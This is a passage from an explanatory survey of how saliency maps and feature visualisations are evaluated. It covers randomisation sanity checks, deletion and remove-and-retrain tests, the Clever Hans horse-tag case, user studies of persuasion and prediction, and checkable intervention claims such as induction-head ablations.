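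The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the attributions keep their plus and minus signs. When they did, the ranking of pixels lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps without signs stayed similar to the original, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks were randomised.

This happens because integrated gradients, with a black baseline, multiplies a gradient by the pixel's value. Suppose a row of pixels from a handwritten digit has the values 0, 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, with arbitrary gradients of 2, −1, −3, 1 and 4. The products are 0, 0, −2.7, 0.8 and 0. The digit still stands out from the background, although the gradients contain no information about it.

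### Shuffled labels and an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. A network can learn such labels only by memorising them. These networks got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Their gradient and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer, and the digit remained clearly visible in the integrated gradients map.

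"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a network or any training, on the same photographs. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backprop. The edge detector draws the outline of a bird without recognising anything, so a similar outline in a saliency map is not enough to show that the network recognised the bird by its shape, though a viewer may read it that way.

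A one-layer network shows why edges appear in saliency maps. The layer applies the same 3-by-3 filter across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter results that include that pixel are positive. In a uniform area, such as clear sky, that pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

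### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the images. A handwritten digit on a black background is the only thing in the picture, so the correct map for a trained network may look much like the map for a randomised one.

They designed tasks in which the two should differ. For one task, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of categories, which included the espresso. For the trained network, maps from the plain gradient and from Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso and ignored the baboon, while maps for a random network highlighted both.

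So Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned, but on an ordinary photograph of one object, its map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also relied on example maps rather than similarity scores. They concluded that their version of the test, which both methods pass, may be too weak to show which is better.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a useless method can get an excellent score. One of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used contains the factor

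(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If a method draws fresh random noise every time, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, the factor is about 0.005, compared with 1 for identical maps. The noise passes the test because the map changed completely, although it never had anything to do with the network. Gradient maps are often noisy, which may partly explain why they did so well.

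They also argued that randomising only the upper layers should leave some of the map unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, a network with connections that carry information past some layers, randomising one late layer left the scores for 1,000 categories fairly similar, so a faithful map should stay similar too. This is a good defence of maps that change little under partial randomisation, but a weaker defence of Guided Backprop, whose maps changed little even when every layer was random.

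Binder and colleagues covered highlighted regions and measured the effect on the network's answer. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. Some of the team had helped to invent LRP and so had a stake in this result, but their argument about noise still holds. The randomisation test can give a reason to distrust a method, but it shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

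### Random networks as a comparison group

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and gives each result a score. If k of the random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

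The paper's experiments use *probes* rather than heatmaps. A probe is a simple program trained to read some property from a network's activations. Probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer of the language model BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, probes beat those on the randomised copies only at the middle layers.

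The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is present in the words themselves and survives passing through random layers. The comparison with random layers therefore separates what the network has computed from what was already in its input, which a comparison with guessing can't do.

In a third experiment, probes estimated the locations of places from their names. Before any further processing, the vectors for the names accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained network's later layers did clearly better than the random ones, so a comparison with random layers can also support a finding.

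For heatmaps, the paper suggests scoring how well the map predicts the effects of changing the input, and comparing that score with the scores from random networks. This would avoid one of Binder and colleagues' objections, because a map of pure noise would not predict those effects.

### Deleting and restoring pixels

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores that measure such effects directly. For the *deletion* score, a program removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the network's probability for its original answer after each step. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. For the *insertion* score, the program starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.

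Suppose a network gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a cat, and we divide the photograph into four patches. Map A ranks the patch with the ears first, and map B ranks it third. The probabilities after each deletion might be

| Map | 1 patch removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

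and map A has the better score.

If patches work in combination, the best single patch may not belong to the best pair, and then no ranking can be right at every step. Suppose restoring patch 1 alone gives a probability of 0.5, while patch 2 or patch 3 alone gives 0.4. Patches 2 and 3 together give 0.9, but either of them with patch 1 gives only 0.6. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel show in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) that the ranking with the best insertion score identifies the best set of every size if each best set contains the next smaller one.

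They also trained a network to draw heatmaps that score well on insertion. The maps did well on some other tests, including a randomisation test. But optimising a map for a score makes a high score weaker evidence that the map is good in other ways.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A network trained on ordinary photographs may fail on one with grey squares simply because the image is unlike its training data. In the cat example, suppose a single grey square anywhere reduces the probability to 0.2. Map A might then give 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and map B 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The averages are 0.125 and 0.15, so both maps appear excellent and the difference between them almost disappears.

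In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was evidently still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

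They therefore proposed a test called *remove and retrain* (ROAR). For each method, they drew maps for all the training and test images and replaced the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the total. They then trained five networks from scratch on the damaged images. If the maps had ranked the important pixels highest, these networks should do badly.

They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 measurements, only four of which were informative, and ranked the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until they had removed all 12 useless measurements.

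On three collections of photographs, removing the pixels chosen by the plain gradient, integrated gradients or Guided Backprop lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. These methods also did no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Averaging the squared maps instead, or taking the variance of the maps, did far better than random.

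These results are less damaging to the basic methods than they look, because the retrained network differs from the one the map was supposed to explain. If the original network used only the Celsius column of a dataset that also gives Fahrenheit, the retrained one could use Fahrenheit with no loss of accuracy, and a faithful map would fail the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of duplicated information and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the copies are gone.

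Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, which gives an advantage to smooth maps because they remove whole regions at once. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a direct check, in which smoothing one method's maps was enough to bring its retraining results level with those of the leading methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in this kind of test.

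A retrained network can also learn the answer from the shape or position of the deleted region. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network that must say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, and the tester replaces it with a grey patch. The retrained network can then answer correctly by looking for the patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. They found that such leaks matter for popular methods on real data. They fill the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, plus some noise, so that the shape of the hole is harder to detect. With this fill they could skip the retraining, and the ranking of methods depended less on whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first. However, *On Pitfalls of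 RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the bias towards blurry maps in their test as well.

### How the fill changes the verdict

Petsiuk and colleagues had already noticed that the fill matters. If an oval region is restored against a plain colour, the network may classify it as a balloon. They therefore used a blurred background for insertion. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the missing details of a small blurred patch. These reasons are sensible, but using different fills means that the two scores measure the network's response to different kinds of damage.

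*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared several fills on breast MRI scans, using a Transformer that classified each scan as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Patches were replaced with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright one, or the lowest value in the scan. The paper also tested *attention masking*, which leaves the image unchanged but prevents the Transformer from using the chosen patches. The table gives deletion scores for some of the methods, where lower is better.

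| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights across layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. With the black fill, no method was much better than a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, all three were clearly better than random. Black patches probably disrupt the network wherever they are, so testing with only the black fill could have led someone to conclude wrongly that the heatmaps were worthless.

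In Poolpol and colleagues' experiments, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout came top with every fill, and the differences between them were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. These results give only limited support to the paper's claim that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. The fill had a much larger effect on whether the methods appeared to work at all than on how they ranked.

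They also found that comparing Grad-CAM with plain attention can be unfair, because Grad-CAM can produce a separate map for each possible diagnosis, while a plain attention map is the same for all of them. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, and the last layer's attention did better, at 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from tailoring the map to one diagnosis. All these results are for one network, which was right only 57% of the time, though a map can be faithful to a poor classifier.

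A more realistic fill may help. *IBO* (2024) describes a program that replaces parts of microscope images with generated healthy tissue. With this fill, the ranking of heatmap methods was closer to a reference ranking than with other fills. But the reference ranking scored heatmaps by their overlap with regions marked in advance, which tests localisation. The result would be stronger evidence if the reference had measured what the network relied on.

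### Highlighting the right object

A *localisation* test checks whether a heatmap's bright area falls on the object or lesion that people have marked. Petsiuk and colleagues use a picture of a car on a road to explain how such a test can penalise a faithful map. If the network's "car" classification depends partly on the road, a faithful map should highlight the road, which would lower its localisation score.

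Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, compared localisation and faithfulness on brain scans. They trained one network in the usual way to distinguish three types of tumour, and another with the added requirement that flipping or cropping a scan should flip or crop its Grad-CAM heatmap in the same way.

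The extra training improved localisation. The brightest point lay inside the tumour in 36.02% of cases, up from 27.24%, and the share of the heat inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. Results on the faithfulness tests were mixed. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a test that removed whole regions gave 0.57 for both networks. These scores varied by about 0.07 between different divisions of the patients, so the changes are too small to show either a gain or a loss.

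The extra training changed the classifier as well as its heatmaps. The second network may have relied more on the tumour, in which case both sets of maps could be equally faithful to their own networks. A heatmap that highlights areas outside the tumour isn't necessarily wrong on this dataset, because earlier researchers had found that a program can identify the tumour type from other parts of the images. For pituitary tumours, the ordinary network classified about 95% of cases correctly, but the heatmap's brightest point was inside the tumour in only 7%.

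A map can also be too precise. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise hand signs and drew two kinds of heatmap. Grad-CAM highlighted the whole hand and a little of its surroundings. Grad-CAM++, a later variant, produced sharper maps that fitted tightly around the fingers. The sharper maps look like the better explanation because some signs differ only in the position of one finger.

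On 200 test images, the sharper maps did worse. Their deletion score was 0.110, compared with 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for a random order. Their insertion score was 0.774, compared with 0.888 for Grad-CAM and 0.605 for a random order. When Ahmed and Syfullah masked each image with its own heatmap, the network's confidence fell by an average of 97% with Grad-CAM++ and 54% with Grad-CAM. They concluded that the network uses the whole hand, so the broader maps are more accurate.

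The masking result is weak evidence by itself, because a smaller bright area leaves less of the image to recognise. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that broad maps also tend to do better on insertion, while sharp ones tend to do better on deletion. The deletion result is the most convincing because the broader maps won on a test that usually favours sharp ones. The random order is a less demanding comparison, because it removes scattered pixels while a heatmap removes a solid area. Removing a solid area of the same size elsewhere in the image would have been a fairer control.

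Ahmed and Syfullah also ran a randomisation test. After they randomised the network's final stage and the part that produces the answer, the Grad-CAM maps faded to an almost even colour. The maps evidently depend on the learned weights, but the test doesn't show whether the finger or the palm matters more.

### The photographer's tag

In the best-known success for heatmaps, they highlighted something other than the object a classifier was meant to recognise. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), examined two very accurate programs that recognised horses in photographs, a neural network and an older type of classifier. LRP heatmaps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider. For some photographs, the older classifier's heatmaps were brightest in the lower left corner, where a line of text named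 the source of the picture.

About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag. The test pictures came from the same collection, so relying on the tag improved the classifier's test results, and its accuracy did not reveal the problem. A localisation test would have given these heatmaps a low score because they missed the horse.

The heatmap alone couldn't show whether the classifier relied on the tag, because lettering has sharp edges and an edge detector would have highlighted the tag too. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore edited the pictures. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag from its picture, and it changed its answer from "car" to "horse" when they added the tag to a picture of a car.

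The second edit is especially convincing. Removing a tag leaves an altered patch, which might cause a classification error for the same reason as a grey square. But an altered patch alone gives no particular reason to expect the classifier to label a car as a horse. The heatmap showed the researchers where to look, and either edit could have disproved the claim that the classifier uses the tag as evidence of a horse.

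## Studies of readers: what pictures persuade people of, and whether they help

Lapuschkin and colleagues could edit the photographs to check what their heatmaps suggested about the photographer's tag, but most viewers of a heatmap have only the picture. Experiments with such viewers have measured whether a picture convinces them, whether it helps them predict what a model will do, and whether it helps them make better decisions. These outcomes don't always go together. The 64 = 65 picture convinces people of something false, and Jacovi and Goldberg's invented heatmap of random words improves people's decisions without giving them any idea how the model works.

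### A picture with and without a description

Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, tested how much mathematicians trust a picture of Young's inequality. The inequality concerns a curve y = φ(x) that starts at zero and keeps rising. If ψ is the inverse of φ, then for any a and b that aren't negative,

ab ≤ ∫₀ᵃ φ(x) dx + ∫₀ᵇ ψ(y) dy

The first integral is the area under the curve as far as a, and the second is the area between the curve and the vertical axis as far up as b. Together these areas always cover a rectangle with sides a and b. They cover it exactly if the curve passes through the rectangle's far corner, and otherwise they extend beyond it. For example, if φ(x) = x² and a = 2, the first area is 8/3. With b = 4, the second area is 16/3 and the total is 8, which equals ab. With b = 1, the second area is 2/3 and the total is 10/3, which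 is more than ab = 2.

The participants were 56 research mathematicians at American universities and 58 undergraduates at three leading British ones. Everyone saw the inequality and the same two images, and some, chosen at random, also saw a paragraph describing the images. They rated how strongly this evidence supported the claim, ignoring anything else they knew about it. Five unrelated questions disguised the purpose of the experiment.

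| Rating of the claim | Mathematicians, with text | Mathematicians, picture only | Students, with text | Students, picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely true | 19 | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| Almost certain | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Very likely | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| More likely than not | 0 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| No useful information | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

About half of the people who had the text chose "definitely true", compared with about a fifth of those who had only the picture. The text may have persuaded more people because it showed them where to look. To test this, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos ran a second experiment, with 24 mathematicians in Australia and 39 British students, in which arrows pointed out the important parts of the picture. The text was still more persuasive than the arrows. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos concluded that mathematicians worry less about relying on a picture when they also have the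 same information in words.

The text may have done slightly more than that. It mentions that φ and ψ have the same graph with the axes swapped, which is why the second integral is the area beside the vertical axis. Arrows can point to that area without showing why it equals the integral. Some readers may therefore have been responding to a better argument.

The experiment also used a true claim and a sound picture, so it can't show whether a description would help anyone reject a picture like the one for 64 = 65. Readers can misjudge written arguments too. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos cite a 2003 study by Selden and Selden in which students did no better than chance at telling a correct proof from invalid arguments that resembled proofs. The students improved considerably when an interviewer encouraged them to reflect.

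In an earlier experiment by Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, mathematicians rated a visual argument nearly 20 percentage points higher if they knew that the famous mathematician J. E. Littlewood had written it. The name had no such effect on students. They tended to object to pictures on principle, with comments such as "I was taught that a picture is not a proof", while the mathematicians considered how easily they could turn the picture into a formal proof.

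### What people learn from a square of dots

Training also affects how certain people are that a pattern continues. Relaford-Doyle and Núñez (2017), in *When does a ‘visual proof by induction’ serve a proof-like function*, used the picture in which L-shaped layers of 1, 3, 5 and more dots build up a square. They tested 25 university students who had never taken a course on proofs and 24 people who had done well in one.

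Some participants saw the theorem beside the picture, some saw the theorem with the answer left blank, and some were told only that a mathematician had drawn the picture while trying to prove something about sums of odd numbers. Three of the nine untrained students in this last group worked out the theorem, while all eight who had the full statement understood it. Most of the nine, then, did not get a definite claim from the picture alone.

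Nearly everyone in both groups who understood the theorem was willing to extend it beyond the six layers in the picture, and agreed that the first eight odd numbers add up to 64. The interviewer then suggested that the theorem might fail for some very large number. Of the 22 trained people, 17 strongly resisted this idea, compared with 5 of the 16 untrained students who had generalised the theorem. The other untrained students apparently took the picture as good evidence but not proof.

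Many untrained students had also missed that the dots form a square, which is what makes the argument work. Ten of them explained the theorem by going through particular cases, and none of the ten mentioned the square. Some copied the picture so that the dots no longer formed a square.

This is evidence against James Robert Brown's view that such pictures convince people equally whether or not they know mathematical induction. It is weaker evidence that trained people got their certainty from the picture, because only eight of them could use it to argue rigorously that there are no large counterexamples. The course had taught them induction, so some may have been sure of the theorem because they knew how to prove it another way.

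### Do brain images make bad arguments look good?

Leavitt and Morcos's warning that a striking graphic can give people a false sense of understanding resembles an older worry about brain scans. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007) gave 156 students three short, made-up news articles about brain research, each containing a reasoning error. One article reported that watching television and doing arithmetic activate the same part of the brain, and concluded that television improves math ability.

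Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar chart and one with no picture, then rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning made sense. The articles with brain images got the highest ratings. Adding a bar chart of the same data did not improve the ratings, so having a picture was not enough to make an article more persuasive.

In a second experiment, 128 students gave higher ratings to articles with brain images than to articles with colourful maps of brain activity that were harder to recognise as a brain. This result is fragile because the test statistic, t = 1.85, is significant by the usual standard only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of an effect in the opposite direction.

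In their third experiment, McCabe and Castel used a real BBC article titled "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". The 108 students agreed more with its conclusion, that brain scans can work as a lie detector, when the article included a brain image. The image did not affect whether they thought the title was a good summary.

Michael, Newman and colleagues wanted to build on this work but had trouble reproducing the basic effect. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013) reports ten experiments they ran with 1,971 people, including students, members of the public and paid online workers. They used the BBC article because it had produced the largest effect in the original study.

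Combining the new results with the original ones, they estimated that a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. The average would rise by that much if 7 in every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest didn't move. The original estimate was 0.26. Results from the ten experiments ranged from −0.06 to 0.32, but chance could plausibly explain the variation.

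Neuroscience in words had a clearer effect. Michael and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Weisberg and colleagues in which people rated bad explanations of scientific findings. Adding neuroscience to the wording raised the ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). The BBC article already contained such language, so the image may have had little further effect.

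Munoz, writing for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, reports that Cayce Hook and Martha Farah reached a similar conclusion in 2013. They thought neuroscience might be especially persuasive, but not necessarily because of the images. A commentary published by the radio station KNKX (2013) describes some contrary evidence from Schweitzer and colleagues, who found that brain images did have an effect under certain conditions, perhaps when the images were prominent and people had no better way to judge the research.

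The ten replications are much stronger evidence than the single experiment they repeated, and they make it hard to argue that a scientific picture persuades people just by being there. The mathematicians in Inglis and Mejía-Ramos's experiments were, if anything, wary of a picture without words. But neither result settles how persuasive heatmaps are. The brain images only repeated information already in the articles, while a heatmap may be a viewer's only evidence of how a network reached its answer. Schweitzer and colleagues did find an effect under conditions closer to the heatmap viewer's.

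### Which photograph excites the unit more?

Researchers can also give people a task with a right answer. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether feature visualisations help people predict how a unit inside an image classifier will respond. Each participant saw nine images that strongly excite the unit on one side of the screen and nine that excite it least on the other. The participant chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, would excite the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

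In the first experiment, ten people did this with synthetic images, with ordinary photographs, and with no example images. They were right 82% of the time with the synthetic images, 92% with the photographs, and close to chance with no examples. People would score 82% if they knew the answer in 64% of cases and guessed in the rest, and 92% if they knew it in 84% of cases and guessed in the rest.

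When participants answered correctly, they were also faster with photographs, by nearly four seconds on average, and more often very confident. In a second experiment, 23 people answered correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% of the time with synthetic images. People familiar with such networks did no better than beginners. Results did not differ significantly between units that researchers had picked out as easy to interpret and units chosen at random.

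Finding an image intuitive was different from answering correctly. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and some found them exhausting to interpret. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when people picked the correct photograph, and didn't know how the participants had done it. A picture can evidently help someone predict a unit's response without giving them an explanation they could put into words.

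Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles ordinary images. This is a good reply for someone who wants to predict responses to ordinary photographs, but it doesn't address a subtler argument for synthetic images, which is that they separate the feature that causes a response from others that merely appear alongside it. Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two excites the unit.

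### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the unit's response as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that would excite the unit more. If synthetic images isolate the cause of a response, people who have seen them should know which part of the photograph matters.

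Each of the five versions of the experiment had 50 online participants. Those who saw synthetic images were right about 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, a mix of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch were right 66% to 67% of the time. Those who saw no example images were still right 60% of the time.

Someone who knew nothing about the unit could have scored 63%, nearly as high as participants who saw the pictures, by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered. The two lead researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

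These results count against the claim that synthetic images are especially good at showing causes, but the test has limits. A square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part that matters, and for some photographs the two copies produced fairly similar responses. People did better when the responses differed more. The example images helped somewhat, and for a few units people were right most of the time.

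### Larger networks and slightly harder photographs

The early experiments all used one network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the task that uses two different photographs and tested 767 units from nine networks. The smallest network, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Two of the networks had been trained on 400 million images. More than 1,900 people took part.

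People shown photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks. Synthetic images were less helpful for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and some of the newest were slightly harder. Synthetic images were noticeably more helpful for one network trained to resist small, misleading changes to its input than for its ordinary counterpart, but photographs still worked better.

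At first, the two photographs came from the very top and bottom of a unit's range of responses. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder by taking the photograph that activated the unit more from around the 99th percentile. Accuracy with photographs fell sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. The units people understood well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder version.

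Theorems about feature visualisation give one reason to expect such a drop, since two units can share a best image and still respond differently to every other image. The experiment shows that the problem arises with real units too. A person who scores 80% on the easy task may have learned what the unit's most extreme images look like but little about how it responds to other images.

### Clearer pictures

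Newer methods produce images that are much easier to recognise. In a study reported in *VITAL* (2025), 58 people rated how well images matched a category name and how well images for units inside a network matched photographs that excite those units. They also described images in their own words. Images made with the new method got more high ratings than those from older methods, and people's descriptions of them were closer to the correct category, as measured by a program that compares the meanings of texts.

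These mostly measure how recognisable an image is. The method matches its images to real photographs, which for a whole category are photographs of that category, so it isn't surprising that people can tell the image for "espresso" shows espresso. They may still not know what the network uses to recognise espresso.

A second study, which comes closer to testing prediction, gave 42 people multiple-choice questions about four categories and nine units inside one network. For the inner units, people were right 95% of the time with the new images, 89% with images from the MACO method, and 87% with the older kind of synthetic image that Borowski and colleagues had tested. For the categories, people were right 100% of the time with two methods.

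This is evidence of progress among synthetic images, though thirteen items from one network are a small sample, and scores near 100% make it hard to tell methods apart. *VITAL* also reports no comparison with ordinary photographs, which did better than synthetic images in 2020 and 2023. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues likewise had raters judge how clear an image's meaning was. The recent studies therefore support the claim that feature visualisations have become easier to read, but they do not yet show that people who use them can predict a network's behaviour better than people who look at a few photographs.

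### Heatmaps and the decision to overrule a model

People who use an image classifier at work may care more about when to accept its answers than about its units. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people classify images with a model's assistance. They used general photographs and a harder collection of dog breeds, and some of the images were designed to fool the model. Overall, heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar images in the model's training data.

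In the dog-breed task, people who worked with the model and its heatmaps did worse than the model alone. For example, suppose a model correctly names the breeds of 80 dogs out of 100. A person looks at its heatmaps, perhaps feels well informed, and overrules it ten times. If the model was right in seven of those cases and the person gives the correct breed in the other three, the team ends up with 76 correct answers.

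A comparison with the model alone doesn't isolate the effect of the heatmap, because it also includes the effect of letting a person overrule the model. People who saw the model's answers without heatmaps might have done as badly, or worse. But the result does show that adding a person and a heatmap to a model can do harm, contrary to a common hope.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that automatic scores for heatmaps correlated poorly with how well people and the model performed together. Researchers have practical reasons to rely on such scores. Elisha and colleagues note that studies with people are costly and often apply to only one task. For feature visualisations, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

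The automatic scores can be right despite the poor correlation. A deletion score is meant to measure whether the highlighted pixels affect the model's answer. Suppose the model always relies on the dog's head, whether or not it names the right breed. A faithful heatmap would highlight the head every time and get a good deletion score, but it wouldn't help the user decide when to overrule the model. To show that a heatmap improves decisions, researchers have to measure the decisions people make with it.

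The results of such measurements depend a good deal on the task. In 2020, Borowski and colleagues reviewed experiments on explanations of models' decisions and found slightly more with positive results than with unclear or negative ones. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that heatmaps did little to help people understand models in complicated cases but were enough to reveal biases in simpler ones.

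Fel considers two possible explanations. Models may work too differently from people for a heatmap to explain them, or heatmaps may give too little information because they show where a model finds its evidence but not what it finds there. The location was nearly enough to expose the photographer's tag, but it didn't show which feature of the T-wave mattered in the heart recording. To address the second problem, Fel developed a method that extracts recurring visual concepts from a network and estimates how much each one matters to the network's answers.

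## Explanations with checkable claims: interventions and proofs about models

A researcher can make a heatmap's claim checkable by stating it in words and deciding, before running any test, which result would count against it.

### From a bright beak to a prediction

Suppose a network gives a photograph a "bird" score of 0.90, and the saliency map is brightest on the beak. It is correct to say that the map highlights the beak, even if the network doesn't rely on the beak for its score. Testing whether the network does rely on it requires deciding how far the score should fall when the beak is hidden, and what to compare that fall with.

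Suppose the researcher chooses 50 new photographs of birds and writes down a plan. In each one, she will blur the beak and record how far the score falls. She will then blur 20 patches of the same size and shape, one at a time, at random places elsewhere on the bird, and average those falls. The quantity of interest is

D = (fall with the beak hidden) − (average fall with a random patch hidden)

She predicts that D will average at least 0.20 over the 50 photographs. Any lower average counts as a failure.

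In the first photograph, hiding the beak lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.45, and hiding a random patch lowers it to 0.82 on average. The falls are 0.45 and 0.08, so D is 0.37. Suppose that over all 50 photographs, the score falls by an average of 0.31 when the beak is hidden and 0.17 when a random patch is hidden. D then averages 0.14 and the claim fails, even though the first photograph alone would look convincing printed beside the heatmap. More than half of the average fall from hiding the beak would also have occurred with a random patch of the same size.

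The figure of 0.20 is arbitrary, but a reader can see it and argue for a different one. Without it, the researcher could have reported from the 0.14 result that the beak matters more than other parts of the bird, which is true but much weaker than what she set out to show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for researchers to test their findings against explicit alternatives, and the random patches provide one. Researchers mostly use deletion tests to compare heatmap methods rather than to test a stated claim about one network.

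If D had averaged 0.30, the claim would have passed for photographs like these. Finding out whether the beak's shape or its colour mattered would require a separate test with its own prediction and threshold.

### Two pictures that led to tests

Researchers first noticed induction heads as a pattern in attention maps. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, some heads at the second "Aunt" put most of their attention weight on the earlier "Sally", and the model predicts "Sally". Researchers at Anthropic described how two layers can produce this behavior. A head in the first layer adds to each position some information about the word before it, so the position of "Sally" also holds information about "Aunt". A head in the second layer compares the current word with the information added at earlier positions, finds the match and copies "Sally".

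This account predicts what an induction head should do with text that the model can't have learned. Given 25 random words and then the same 25 again, the head should place its weight 24 positions back throughout the second copy, which shows up as a diagonal stripe on the map. The stripe shows only the weights. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tested the effect of such heads by removing them from small models, which then became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. For large models, their evidence was mainly that induction heads and this ability appeared together during training, so the claim that the heads account for most of the ability was less secure there.

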